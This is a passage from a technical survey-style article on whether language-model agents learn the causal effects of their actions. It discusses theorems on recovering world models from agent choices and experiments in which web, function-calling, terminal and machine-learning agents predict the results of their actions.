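The mistake also affects what the agent learns afterwards. In the engineers' logs, 114 of the 294 failed deployments involved sound builds, so after a failure, an agent that conditions on its own decision still assigns a 39% probability to the build being sound. The correct figure for an agent that deploys blindly is 120 out of 3,720, or 3%. An agent that makes this mistake might well attribute the failure to the network and deploy the same broken build again.

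The gap disappears if the agent sees what the engineers saw. A sound build deploys successfully 98% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time, regardless of who decides to deploy it or why. Once the agent knows which kind of build it has, the decision to deploy gives it no further information about the build, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to reveal the hidden factor. A coding agent with the test results in its context may be in this position, but not one that learned from logs of decisions that engineers based on unrecorded conversations.

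### What each kind of training supplies

A language model first learns from text that people wrote. Like the deployment logs, much of this text records what people did and what happened next but leaves out some of what they knew. Training the model to predict such text rewards the 95% answer, because that is the correct prediction of what the log will contain.

Engineers may then train the model to imitate recorded runs of an agent. What the model can learn from these runs depends on who made the decisions and what they could see. If a person made them while looking at a screen that the recording leaves out, the recording has the same flaw as the deployment logs. If another language model made them using only the context in the recording, nothing outside that context influenced its choices, and the recorded results are a fair guide to what those actions do. But if developers keep only the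 successful runs, every recorded deployment works, and a model that learned to predict results from them would always expect success.

In reinforcement learning, the model's own sampled actions affect the environment, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's action in this setting as an intervention on the course of events. This is because the program samples each action using probabilities that the model computed from its context, so a hidden fact such as the soundness of a build can't affect the choice unless the context gives some sign of it. If an agent that can't see soundness deploys half of the 10,000 builds at random, about 3,000 of those 5,000 builds are sound and about 3,140 deployments succeed, which gives the correct success rate of 63% for deploying without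 information about soundness.

The reward also depends on this figure. Suppose a successful deployment earns one point and a failed one loses two. Deploying would earn an average of 0.85 points at a 95% success rate but lose about 0.1 at 63%, so training should teach the agent not to deploy unchecked builds. Its forecasts won't necessarily improve, because this kind of reinforcement learning changes which actions the model takes and may never require it to predict their results. An agent could learn to avoid deploying unchecked builds and still write, if asked, that deployment nearly always works.

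Ortega and colleagues mention a common perception that sequence models lack an understanding of the cause and effect of their actions. The formal argument for a limit on how far a model trained only on text can get beyond association comes from the causal hierarchy theorem. As Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, the theorem shows that data from passive observation are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. For example, suppose the engineers at another company deploy a random 59% of their builds, and their deployments succeed 95% of the time whatever the build is like. The two companies' logs would have the same statistics, so the logs alone couldn't reveal that blind deployment would succeed 95% of the time at this company but 63% of the time at the first.

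But people write far more than logs. They write up randomised trials, explain in bug reports that the fault disappeared when they changed only one setting, and complain that a colleague deployed without running the tests. A sentence such as "we deployed a thousand builds picked at random and 630 worked" reports the result of an intervention. A guide that gives the engineers' deployment rule and the success rates for sound and unsound builds contains everything needed to calculate the 63%. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what can be learned from records of certain variables, but reports of experiments on those variables are additional evidence. So the strong claim that a model trained on text cannot learn anything about interventions seems wrong to me in principle.

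A weaker version of the argument still holds. A model trained to predict text should predict 95% when the text looks like the engineers' logs and 63% when it looks like the report of a trial. Both are correct predictions of text. When the model works as an agent, its context looks rather like an engineer's log, with commands followed by results, and the training objective doesn't require it to predict 63% instead when the next command is its own. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach a system to make either kind of prediction, depending on whether its error signals are factual or counterfactual. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training on text teaches the right kind for an agent.

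### What a robust agent must have learned

The argument in favour goes from what an agent can do to what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that tries to maximise utility when it makes a decision, in an environment where some variables cause others. Interventions then change the environment, for example by forcing a variable to a certain value. The agent is told what has changed but gets no further training. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug. To keep making good decisions there, the doctor has to know how the drug affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

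Their first theorem concerns an agent that makes the best possible decision after every such intervention, including random mixtures of them. One can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence utility from the agent's decisions alone. The theorem assumes that some change in the environment would change the best decision, and it excludes a few finely balanced environments. A second theorem covers imperfect agents. When the agent's loss of utility is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the loss, and the recovered graph may lack some weak causal links. A third theorem shows the converse, that someone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for all these interventions.

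The proof shows how to work out the effect of an action from an agent's guesses, by finding the point at which the agent switches from one guess to another. In a simplified, invented example, the agent guesses whether a build will be slow or fast, and gets a point if it is right. Deleting the cache makes a build slow with probability r, which we want to find. We tell the agent that we will force the build to be fast with probability q and otherwise delete the cache, so the build is slow with probability (1 − q) × r. As we raise q, the agent keeps guessing "slow" until q reaches 0.375, then switches to "fast". At that point the two guesses must be equally likely to be right, so 0.625 × r = 0.5, and r is 0.8.

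To simplify the proofs, Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This assumption fits an agent that classifies images or predicts prices, but not the coding agent, whose deletion changes the build that the user cares about. They expected the result to hold without the assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later proved it for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory and transforms products.

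The theorem rests on a strong assumption, that the agent can cope with interventions on every relevant variable. It doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and can't adapt well either. This agrees with the argument from the deployment logs. A model trained only on those logs can't tell the two companies apart, so it can't perform well at both when it has to deploy blindly, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

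### Recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that agents need an internal representation of the world to pursue a wide range of longer goals. They keep the environment fixed, vary the goal, and recover the environment's transition function, which is the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the agent's action. They are arguing against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it without any internal representation.

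The proof depends on several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never acts at random. It can pursue goals of up to n steps in order, including goals that offer a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

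For any transition with true probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that deleting the cache makes the next build slow with probability 0.8. The bound gives these maximum errors:

| Longest goal (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 steps | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 steps | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

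The length of the goals matters. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best one on goals of 1,001 steps reveals as much as a much more reliable agent does on goals of 101. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned much about such events.

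The recovery procedure estimates a probability from the bets an agent makes. Suppose we want to know how often deleting the cache slows the next build. We ask the agent to restore the cache, delete it and run a build, 100 times over. Its first action commits it to betting either that at most r of the builds will be slow or that more than r will be, so we can see which it chose. It succeeds if the bet is right. A good agent bets on more than r slow builds when r is small, and on at most r when r is large. If the true probability is 0.8, the best agent changes its bet when r reaches 80, and 80 / 100 gives us the probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes our estimate less exact.

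Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, each agent failed completely on some goals, so strictly speaking the theorem didn't apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals. That suggests the result doesn't depend on every assumption holding exactly, at least in small environments.

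A software project is far from meeting these conditions. Its tools change over time, and an agent that deletes a file with no backup may be unable to restore the earlier state. The most important assumption here is that the agent sees everything. It rules out hidden causes, such as the soundness of a build, and without hidden causes conditioning and intervening give the same result. The transition function therefore counts as causal knowledge partly because the assumptions rule out the problem that the deployment example illustrates. Even then, it doesn't contain every causal fact. If builds run slower and the processor runs hotter after a deletion, the transition function gives the probability of the two together but needn't show which causes the other.

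The theorem also has an exception for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that always does what is best for the next state may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. To get a slow build next, it only needs to know which action is most likely to produce one. It would delete the cache whether that worked 80% of the time or 51%, as long as the alternatives were worse. Such an agent still has some knowledge of cause and effect, because it must rank its actions correctly when one is better than another. But it doesn't need to know how much difference an action makes, as it would if it had to weigh a slow build against a deadline.

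### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

A language model agent normally samples its actions at random and sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to such agents. An agent that randomises might place either bet at a given value of r, so the procedure uses the bet that the agent places more often. This requires δ to be less than one half, because an agent with δ equal to one half could choose between the two bets by coin flip every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

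The new bound is somewhat looser. With 100 trials, a true probability of 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.07, and at δ = 0.4 it is about 0.10. In one of Cifuentes's examples, with 20 trials, a true probability of 0.35 and δ = 0.2, the agent's preferred bet could change at 5, 6 or 7, giving an estimate of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering two sequences are enough to recover the probabilities from an agent that doesn't randomise, so the agent has to be good at far fewer goals.

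The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the environment, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the real states, which the agent can't see, so it can reach a goal without noticing. The best way to pursue these goals is to choose a bet with the first action and then move at random, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent only has to choose the better bet. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. A user who asks for a build that passes its visible tests has set a goal of that kind. The extension is valid, but it gives less reassurance about hidden causes than its title might suggest.

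Yamin and colleagues ask what an agent has to remember if nobody tells it which environment it is in. Suppose a coding agent works on two projects that look identical when it chooses whether to delete the cache, but deleting it helps in one project and does harm in the other. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory when it chooses must differ between them, because the same memory and goal would lead to the same choice. For a language model agent, the memory would be its context and the activations computed from that context.

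This comes closer to the representational view of belief, because it concerns what the agent stores as well as what it does. But a difference in memory could be just a mark meaning "leave the cache alone here". For the effects of actions to be decodable from the memory, Yamin and colleagues also require the memory to contain enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a set of additional goals that test what happens next.

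### How far behaviour fixes an agent's beliefs

The behavioural view ties an agent's beliefs to its behaviour, and in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much can be inferred from that behaviour. They assume that the agent chooses as if it had an internal causal model, and define a belief as any probability statement that follows from the model. They call an agent grounded if its model gives the right probabilities for the results of each of its decisions in a given environment. Groundedness is an assumption that the agent's behaviour doesn't necessarily prove, though they think it may be reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment.

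Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Among ordinary patients, treatment 1 has a good outcome 60% of the time and treatment 0 has one 40% of the time. Blood pressure and unobserved factors such as fitness also affect the outcome. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models that agree exactly on how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. Then they suppose that a second drug sets every patient's blood pressure to the better value. Under the first model, treatment 1 then has a good outcome for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the second, the figures are 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. Two systems, each using one of these models, would make the same choices for ordinary patients but opposite choices once the second drug was introduced.

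Its behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Without data, the advantage the system assigns to treatment 1 for these new patients could be anywhere from −1 to +1. The data narrow this to between −0.4 and +0.8, which isn't enough to predict its choice. Watching a grounded agent in several environments narrows the range further. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, our observations don't rule out any choice. This would happen if we told a coding agent only that "the build tool now works differently".

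Uncertainty about what the agent wants also makes its beliefs harder to infer, as the philosophers who define belief and desire together would expect. Suppose the medical system pursues its own idea of health, and counts at least 90% of good outcomes as healthy. The range then widens to between −0.64 and +0.82. If we know nothing about how its goal relates to the outcomes we measure, the range is again −1 to +1.

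For the coding agent, grounding covers the results of its deletions in the project where it trained. If we assume grounding, we know that the agent's model is right about those results. But we can't infer from its behaviour there why deletions have these results, so we also can't infer what the agent would expect if someone moved the cache or changed the tool.

### From a recoverable model to the agent's own beliefs

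Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that an agent's policy, the rule that determines its actions, encodes a world model. They say it doesn't prove that the agent uses this model to plan, or what the agent knows. For example, an agent could look up each action in a huge table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. The betting procedure would work perfectly on this agent, and we would learn that deletions slow the next build 80% of the time. Yet the agent never consults an estimate of what deletions do, and changing the entry for one goal would leave its choices for all the others the same. On the representational view, it has no belief about deletions that could combine with different desires to produce different actions.

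No real model could store such a table, so a model that does well on many goals probably computes its choices more compactly. An internal estimate of what actions do would be a natural way to do that. I think this is a good reason to look for such an estimate, but the theorem doesn't prove that one exists. The procedure can also miss an agent's knowledge. An agent that knows what deletions do but plans badly may bet wrongly, though a probe of its activations might still find that knowledge.

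Representing effects as one's own is a further step. These theorems model a single agent, so the action in the transition function is that agent's by definition, and everything else, including what other people do, is part of the environment. Suppose a colleague's script alone makes 30% of builds slow, and 80% of builds are slow after the agent deletes the cache. An agent that knows both figures knows that deleting the cache makes slow builds 50 percentage points more common, and that may be all it needs to choose well.

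Even with perfect knowledge of the transition function, an agent can't tell which slow builds it caused. Bellot and colleagues face a similar problem with an agent's beliefs about harm, which depend on what would have happened if the agent had decided differently. Suppose 80 of 100 builds are slow after a deletion, and 30 of the 100 would have been slow without it. If those 30 are all among the 80, the deletion caused the other 50, or 62.5% of the slow builds. But deletion might also make some builds faster, for instance by clearing out a damaged cache. If it sped up all 20 of the fast builds, only 10 of the 80 would have been slow anyway, and the deletion caused the other 70, or 87.5%. The transition function is the same in both cases, so the agent would need other evidence, such as a log line showing that the script had run, to tell whether it caused a particular slow build.

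## Experiments in which agents predict files, API responses and web pages

The theorems derive what an agent must know from the choices it makes. Researchers can also ask a model what an action will do, carry out the action and compare the prediction with the result. Since 2024 they have done this with web pages, function calls, files, terminals and whole machine learning experiments. In several of these studies the predictions also determine which action the agent takes, so the results give evidence about whether predictions can guide choices as well as whether they are correct.

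### Recognising the next web page

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. For *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), Chae, Kim and colleagues recorded a person carrying out each of 100 WebArena instructions. They then gave a language model a page from a recording, the correct action and two possible next pages. One was the real next page, and the other was a similarly worded page from the same recording. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right page 54.75% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%, and people did far better than the models.

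Chae and colleagues concluded that these models had no world model of the web, which seems too strong. A page in WebArena's text format runs to about 4,000 tokens, and a model might correctly predict that a click adds an item to the basket yet fail to find the one line that shows it. The test also used only one action per page, so a model could pass by predicting the page that usually comes next in such a task, even if it would have predicted the same page after a different click. To find out whether the model's prediction varied with the action, an experimenter would have to show it one page, two clicks and their two results, and ask which click led to which result.

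A second test gave the models ten actions, only one of which was correct. They chose the right one 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when the researchers also showed it the page that each action would lead to. So GPT-4o could use information about outcomes to choose an action, at least when the researchers provided it.

### Choosing a click by simulating its result

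Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, had a model supply the outcomes itself. Their system, WebDreamer, goes through the same cycle for every action. A model looks at a screenshot of the page and proposes several actions, and a further prompt removes the irrelevant ones. For each action that remains, a model writes a short description of how the page would change. It can also imagine what the agent would do on that predicted page, and continue for a set number of steps. Another prompt then gives each imagined course of events 1 point if it would complete the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages these scores over several simulations of each action, executes the action with the highest average, reads the real page and starts again. In symbols, with o for the current page and a for an action, it chooses

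a* = argmax over a of score(sim(o, a))

In one example, the candidate actions are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the software clicks it.

The alternative is tree search, in which an agent actually tries several actions and goes back when one doesn't help. That works on a test site that researchers can reset, but an agent can't go back after submitting an order on Amazon. Tree search is also slower. On a classified-ads site, it took 749 seconds per task, compared with 184 for WebDreamer.

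With GPT-4o in every role, WebDreamer succeeded at just over 23% of the tasks in VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks that involve images, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4o without simulation and 26.2% for tree search. On 100 tasks on live websites, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37%, and on another 104 from 20.2% to 25%, which is only five more tasks. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulations and had the scoring prompt rate each action directly, the improvement was much smaller, so the forecasts contributed more than reconsidering the options did.

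GPT-4o chose better actions when WebDreamer had it write out what each action would do and compare the predicted results, even though its knowledge of websites was the same without WebDreamer. This suggests that a model can act without using predictions it is able to make.

WebDreamer chose worse actions when it simulated two or three steps ahead instead of one, though it still beat GPT-4o on its own. In the longer simulations, the model tended to simulate next actions that suited the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them. Every first click then seemed to lead towards success, so the predictions no longer helped to choose between clicks.

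Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller predictor, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million recorded interactions. A program visited web pages and chose largely at random what to click, hover over or type, and a larger model described how the screenshot changed after each action. Like blind deployments, random clicks don't depend on hidden facts, so they are better evidence about effects than records of people browsing. With Dreamer-7B as its simulator, WebDreamer had success rates of 35% and 24% on the two sets of live websites. With the same model without this training, the rates were 31% and 19.2%, the second slightly below the result with no simulation.

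Chae and colleagues' web agent uses a similar cycle but divides the work between separate models. GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini proposes the actions, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters predicts the result of each one, and a third model estimates how much progress that result would represent. To train the predictor, the researchers collected 14,000 steps that GPT-4o-mini took on WebArena's sites. An algorithm matched the elements of each page with those of the next and listed which had been added, deleted or updated. A language model turned the list into a short description, and the predictor learned to write such descriptions in advance. The agent's success rate on WebArena rose from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o, and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini.

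The quality of the forecasts seems to have mattered. In a smaller comparison on 200 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the agent succeeded 22% of the time with the trained predictor and 18% when the scoring model saw no forecasts. It succeeded 17.5% of the time with forecasts from an untrained GPT-4o-mini and 14.5% with forecasts from a predictor trained to write out the whole next page. The gap between 22% and 18% is only eight tasks, so the ranking is more informative than the exact differences.

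Comparing actions may have mattered even more. On the map tasks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 11.6% of the time on its own. Its success rate was 13.4% when it saw the forecast for the action it had just chosen and could reconsider, and 22.3% when the software compared forecasts for several actions.

A computer science graduate examined 50 of the predictor's mistakes. In 42% of them, the forecast included something that couldn't be on the page, such as a product that the shop didn't sell. In another 26%, the predictor was wrong about how the site worked. For instance, it predicted that a search would succeed when the agent had typed new words after the old ones without deleting them. Including the user's instruction in the predictor's input may encourage the first kind of error. The instruction doesn't change what a click does, but a predictor that sees it can learn to describe the page the user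 hopes for.

All of these figures come from 2024 models, so they are poor evidence of what newer models can predict. Methods have changed too. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026), the simulator can look things up in the live system, as long as it changes nothing. For example, before predicting what an update to a customer's record will return, it can read the record and the policy that applies. It can also run a short program to produce the exact text of the result. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated 16 complete attempts at each retail task in τ-bench, a benchmark of agents that use tools on behalf of users, and the best was selected. The selected attempt succeeded 89.5% of the time when the simulator could look things up, and 19.3% when it had to predict everything from one prompt.

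A model can understand an action well and still fail to predict its result because it lacks a fact about the current situation. Similarly, a programmer who understands caches may still need to check whether the cache is on before predicting that a build will be slow.

### Predicting whether a function call will work

It is impractical for an agent to try several payments or orders and keep the best. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained the acting model to judge its own function calls before sending one, a method they call DyMo, short for dynamics modelling. They applied it to a small model from Cohere and tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model reads a user's request and a list of functions, then has to write the right call, or none if no function fits.

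In the first training stage, the model learns to write calls from synthetic examples, and it learns from logs of earlier benchmark runs to predict what the benchmark returned for each call. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes two calls for each request, and the benchmark checks both. Training then makes the more successful call more likely and teaches the model to predict the results of both calls, which it sampled itself. Adding the prediction task raised the overall success rate after the second stage from 82% to 86.7%.

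DyMo's predictions cover much less than the paper's phrase "future state" suggests. The benchmark returns either a pass message or an error message for each call, and the researchers score only which of the two the model predicts. After the first stage, the model was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 71% for always giving the more common answer. It was better at judging calls than at writing them, since only 72.8% of its own calls succeeded.

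The trained model can use this ability to choose between possible calls. It samples several, estimates the probability that each would pass, and sends only the most promising one. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64, the average success rate across the benchmark's categories rose from 85.8% to 90.7%. Choosing also made the model more consistent. It succeeded on all eight attempts for 86.1% of requests when it picked each call from eight candidates, compared with 75.6% when it sent the first call it wrote.

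Guo and colleagues also let the model refuse a request when it estimated that no candidate had more than a 92% chance of passing. With 64 candidates, it refused 13.3% of requests, and about 94.5% of the calls it sent were correct. It therefore handled about 82% of all requests correctly, compared with 89% when it always had to answer, so it would have got roughly half of the refused requests right. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong payment is than a refused one.

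DyMo comes closer than the web agents to an agent that acts on its own expectations, because one model writes the calls, predicts their results and chooses between them. But it predicts whether a call is correct, not what the call will cause. If a user asks the coding agent to delete the cache file, the model can predict that the right call will pass without expecting anything about builds, such as that the next one will be slower.

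### Predicting files, tool responses and program output

*Qwen-AgentWorld* tests how well models predict the full text that an environment returns after an agent acts. It covers seven domains: tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to outside tools), web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web pages and desktop computers. The Qwen Team recorded capable agents, mainly Claude models in the text-based domains, working on established benchmarks. The team then gave other models the history up to a certain point and the agent's next action, and asked them to write what the environment returned.

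GPT-5.2 compared each of the 2,170 predictions with the real result and rated the prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier events, realism and completeness. The score is the average of these five ratings, rescaled to 0 to 100. A prediction must reproduce a file's contents exactly if the agent wrote the file earlier in the run. If the file existed before the run began, the prediction only has to be plausible, because no model could predict its exact contents. Timestamps and process numbers only need a sensible format and range.

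| What the model predicts | Qwen's trained predictor | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents and diffs (software engineering) | 68.5 | 66.3 | 64.1 |
| Tool and API responses | 68.2 | 70.1 | 54.9 |
| Program output in a terminal | 57.7 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Web pages | 51.0 | 51.8 | 54.7 |
| Search results | 37.8 | 37.3 | 35.1 |

A prediction can earn marks for looking like the output of the right tool even if its contents are wrong, so a score of 68.5 doesn't mean that 68.5% of the files and diffs were right. When the Qwen Team tried three models as judges, all three gave the highest marks for format and consistency and the lowest for factual accuracy. Factual accuracy matters most for the question of belief. A model that always produced a well-formed build log with the wrong duration would score reasonably well here, but it wouldn't help an agent decide whether to delete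 the cache before a demonstration.

Some predictions required several steps of causal reasoning. In one case, an agent requested data from a local web server and passed the reply to a program that reads JSON. The predictor reasoned that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started and the request would silently return nothing. It therefore predicted that the program would fail with a particular error about empty input. A model relying only on what usually follows such a command would have predicted data. *Qwen-AgentWorld* presents this case as an illustration, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

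In the main test, the models predict the results of other agents' actions. A smaller analysis examined a model's predictions about the results of its own actions. The Qwen Team searched the model's reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks, for explicit predictions of what the environment would do, and compared them with what happened. Before the model was trained in prediction, 69.9% of these predictions were correct, and afterwards 78.3% were. These percentages cover only the turns in which the model chose to make a prediction, and it may have done so mostly when the result was easy to foresee.

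One forecast seems to have changed the agent's plan. The task was to set up a mailing list, and the mail server kept rejecting messages to an address it didn't recognise. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, tried variations of that and ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before it checked the route, so it added the address to the server's list of known recipients, and the task succeeded. The acting model considered an action, predicted that it would fail and chose another, as one would expect from an instrumental belief. But this is a single case that the researchers selected, and they didn't alter the prediction to see whether the action would change.

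### Predicting the results of machine learning experiments

Agents that do machine learning research spend most of their time waiting for programs to train models. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to read a program and predict what the program would print, including any error message, the training log and the final score. The model learned from 497,056 programs that five other models had written for 17 tasks. About 59% of those programs had crashed or run out of time, and the researchers kept them so that the model wouldn't expect every program to work.

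Effects are easier to learn from logs in this case because the predictor, unlike a model trained on the engineers' deployment logs, is given most of what determines the result: the program, a description of the data, the installed packages and the time limit.

On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, MLE-World's predictions agreed with the real output 77.9% of the time. Predictions from the best of the larger models prompted without this training agreed 41.1% of the time. MLE-World also named the correct type of error, or correctly predicted none, for 86.4% of programs. Always predicting the most common outcome for the task would have been right 34.2% of the time, and copying the record of the most similar known program 41.1% of the time. MLE-World's predictions must therefore depend on details of the particular program. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's predictions vary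 with the action. Its predictions of the programs' scores are less impressive, because it predicted 78.1% of scores to within 5%, but the task alone was enough to predict 55.2%.

On three tasks that were not in its training data, MLE-World's agreement with the real output fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the best larger model. The drop means that much of what it had learned was specific to the tasks it was trained on. It was weakest at predicting which programs would run out of time, because that depends on how fast the code runs as well as what it does.

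The researchers then used the predictions to guide an agent that relied on another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write its code. At each step the agent had four candidate programs, and one of five methods selected, revised or combined them based on their predicted results. Over 12 hours, the agent's average position on the tasks' leaderboards rose from the 45th percentile to between the 47th and the 52nd, depending on the method. Most of these gains are no more than 1.5 times their standard error, so only the largest, 6.7 points, is clearly distinguishable from chance.

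A more controlled comparison used the same 150 starting situations with and without predictions. In one version, a model compared the same four programs in pairs, with or without their predicted outputs. The program it chose reached an average percentile of 15.4 with the predictions and 13.0 without. When a model instead combined the four programs into a new one, the averages were 20.6 with the predictions and 14.0 without. Since the starting situations were the same, the predictions probably account for the difference.

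Ko and colleagues also replaced real runs with confident predictions, which cut running time by 30% to 40% with little change in the results. The agent then plans its next step from a predicted log as if the program had run. It never runs a program that MLE-World predicts will time out, so no real run can correct a mistaken prediction of that kind.

### Separate predictors and acting models

These experiments differ in who makes the prediction, whether it covers different actions from the same situation, and whether it decides what happens next.

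| Experiment | Who predicts | Different actions from the same situation | Prediction decides the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-page test of Chae and colleagues | The model under test | No | No |
| WebDreamer | A separate call to the acting model, or a separate model | Yes | Yes |
| Web agent of Chae and colleagues | A separate model | Yes | Yes |
| DyMo | The acting model | Yes | Yes |
| Main test in *Qwen-AgentWorld* | A model predicting for other agents | No | No |
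| Forecasts in an agent's reasoning, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* | The acting model | Only if the agent considers several | Not tested |
| MLE-World's accuracy test | A separate model | Yes | No |
| MLE-World's search | A separate model | Yes | Yes |

In WebDreamer, DyMo and the web agent with the trained predictor, software picks the action with the highest score. The prediction guides the choice because an engineer programmed the software that way. Whether the prediction counts as the agent's own expectation depends on what we take the agent to be. If the agent is the whole program, its predictions vary with its options and reliably determine which one it picks, which on the behavioural view is much of what it takes to have a belief. If the agent is the language model that proposes the clicks, the prediction is more like outside advice, and is little evidence of what the model expects when it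 acts without such help.

A separate predictor would also give the same forecast whoever was going to act. This is correct for the effect itself, since deleting a cache file slows the build no matter who deletes it. DyMo uses the same weights to write and judge calls, but it learned to judge them partly from logs, and its scoring likewise doesn't depend on whether it wrote the call. An agent with a belief about its own action must also connect the general fact to what it is about to do, and later tell its own effects from other changes, which none of these experiments required.

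Training data can teach a predictor to confuse what an action causes with what merely happens after it. Chae and colleagues listed every change between one page and the next as a result of the agent's click. This is nearly true on a private copy of a website, because nobody else is using it. On a live website, another customer might buy the last item in stock just as the agent clicks, and a predictor trained this way would learn that the click made the item disappear. The Qwen Team removed turns on phones, web pages and desktops in which nothing changed, because most were due to slow systems and they taught the model to copy the previous screen. This is sensible for training a simulator, but it also removes examples in which an action had no effect.

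The web agents compare one click with another rather than with leaving the page alone. This is enough for choosing between clicks, but contingency also depends on what happens without the action. Suppose a predictor forecasts a slow build whether the coding agent deletes the cache file or the log folder. The agent can't tell from these forecasts whether both deletions slow the build or neither does. It would also need a forecast for a build with both left in place.

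## Training experiments on whether better prediction leads to better action

If a coding agent decides when to delete the cache by predicting how slow the next build will be, making its predictions worse should make its decisions worse. In WebDreamer and DyMo, predictions affected the choice because software compared the options and picked the best one. Researchers have also trained models to predict results and then let them act without such software. If a model acts better after this training, it may have learned more about what its actions do, or the training may have changed something else, such as how often the model writes valid commands.

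### Training an agent to predict the next observation

Imitation learning trains a model on an expert's recorded runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write its loss as

−Σ log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, including any tool outputs so far, a is the expert's action and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to that action. Like the usual fine-tuning on recorded runs, this leaves tool outputs out of the loss. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, leave them out of their basic reinforcement learning loss too, so neither loss directly rewards an agent for expecting the right build log.

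Next-observation training adds this missing score. In the early experience method, the model goes back to each situation in the expert's runs, samples several actions of its own and tries them. The environment might return an error message after the model enters an invalid date in a flight booking form, for example. The model then learns to predict these results by lowering the loss

−Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

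where s′ is the observation that followed action a. Since the data contain different actions from the same situation, the model has to take the action into account to predict well. The same weights then learn to imitate the expert, so what the model learned about results can influence how it acts.

Zhang and colleagues compared next-observation training with imitation alone, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Next-observation training did better in all 24 comparisons. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. On ALFWorld, a text-based environment with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin, it raised the largest model's rate from 80.5% to 85.9%. They also trained the largest model to prefer the expert's actions to its own alternatives, without showing it the results of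 those actions. Its success rate on WebShop was then 53.1%, compared with 58.6% after next-observation training, so seeing the results probably helped. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and training without the results was unstable.

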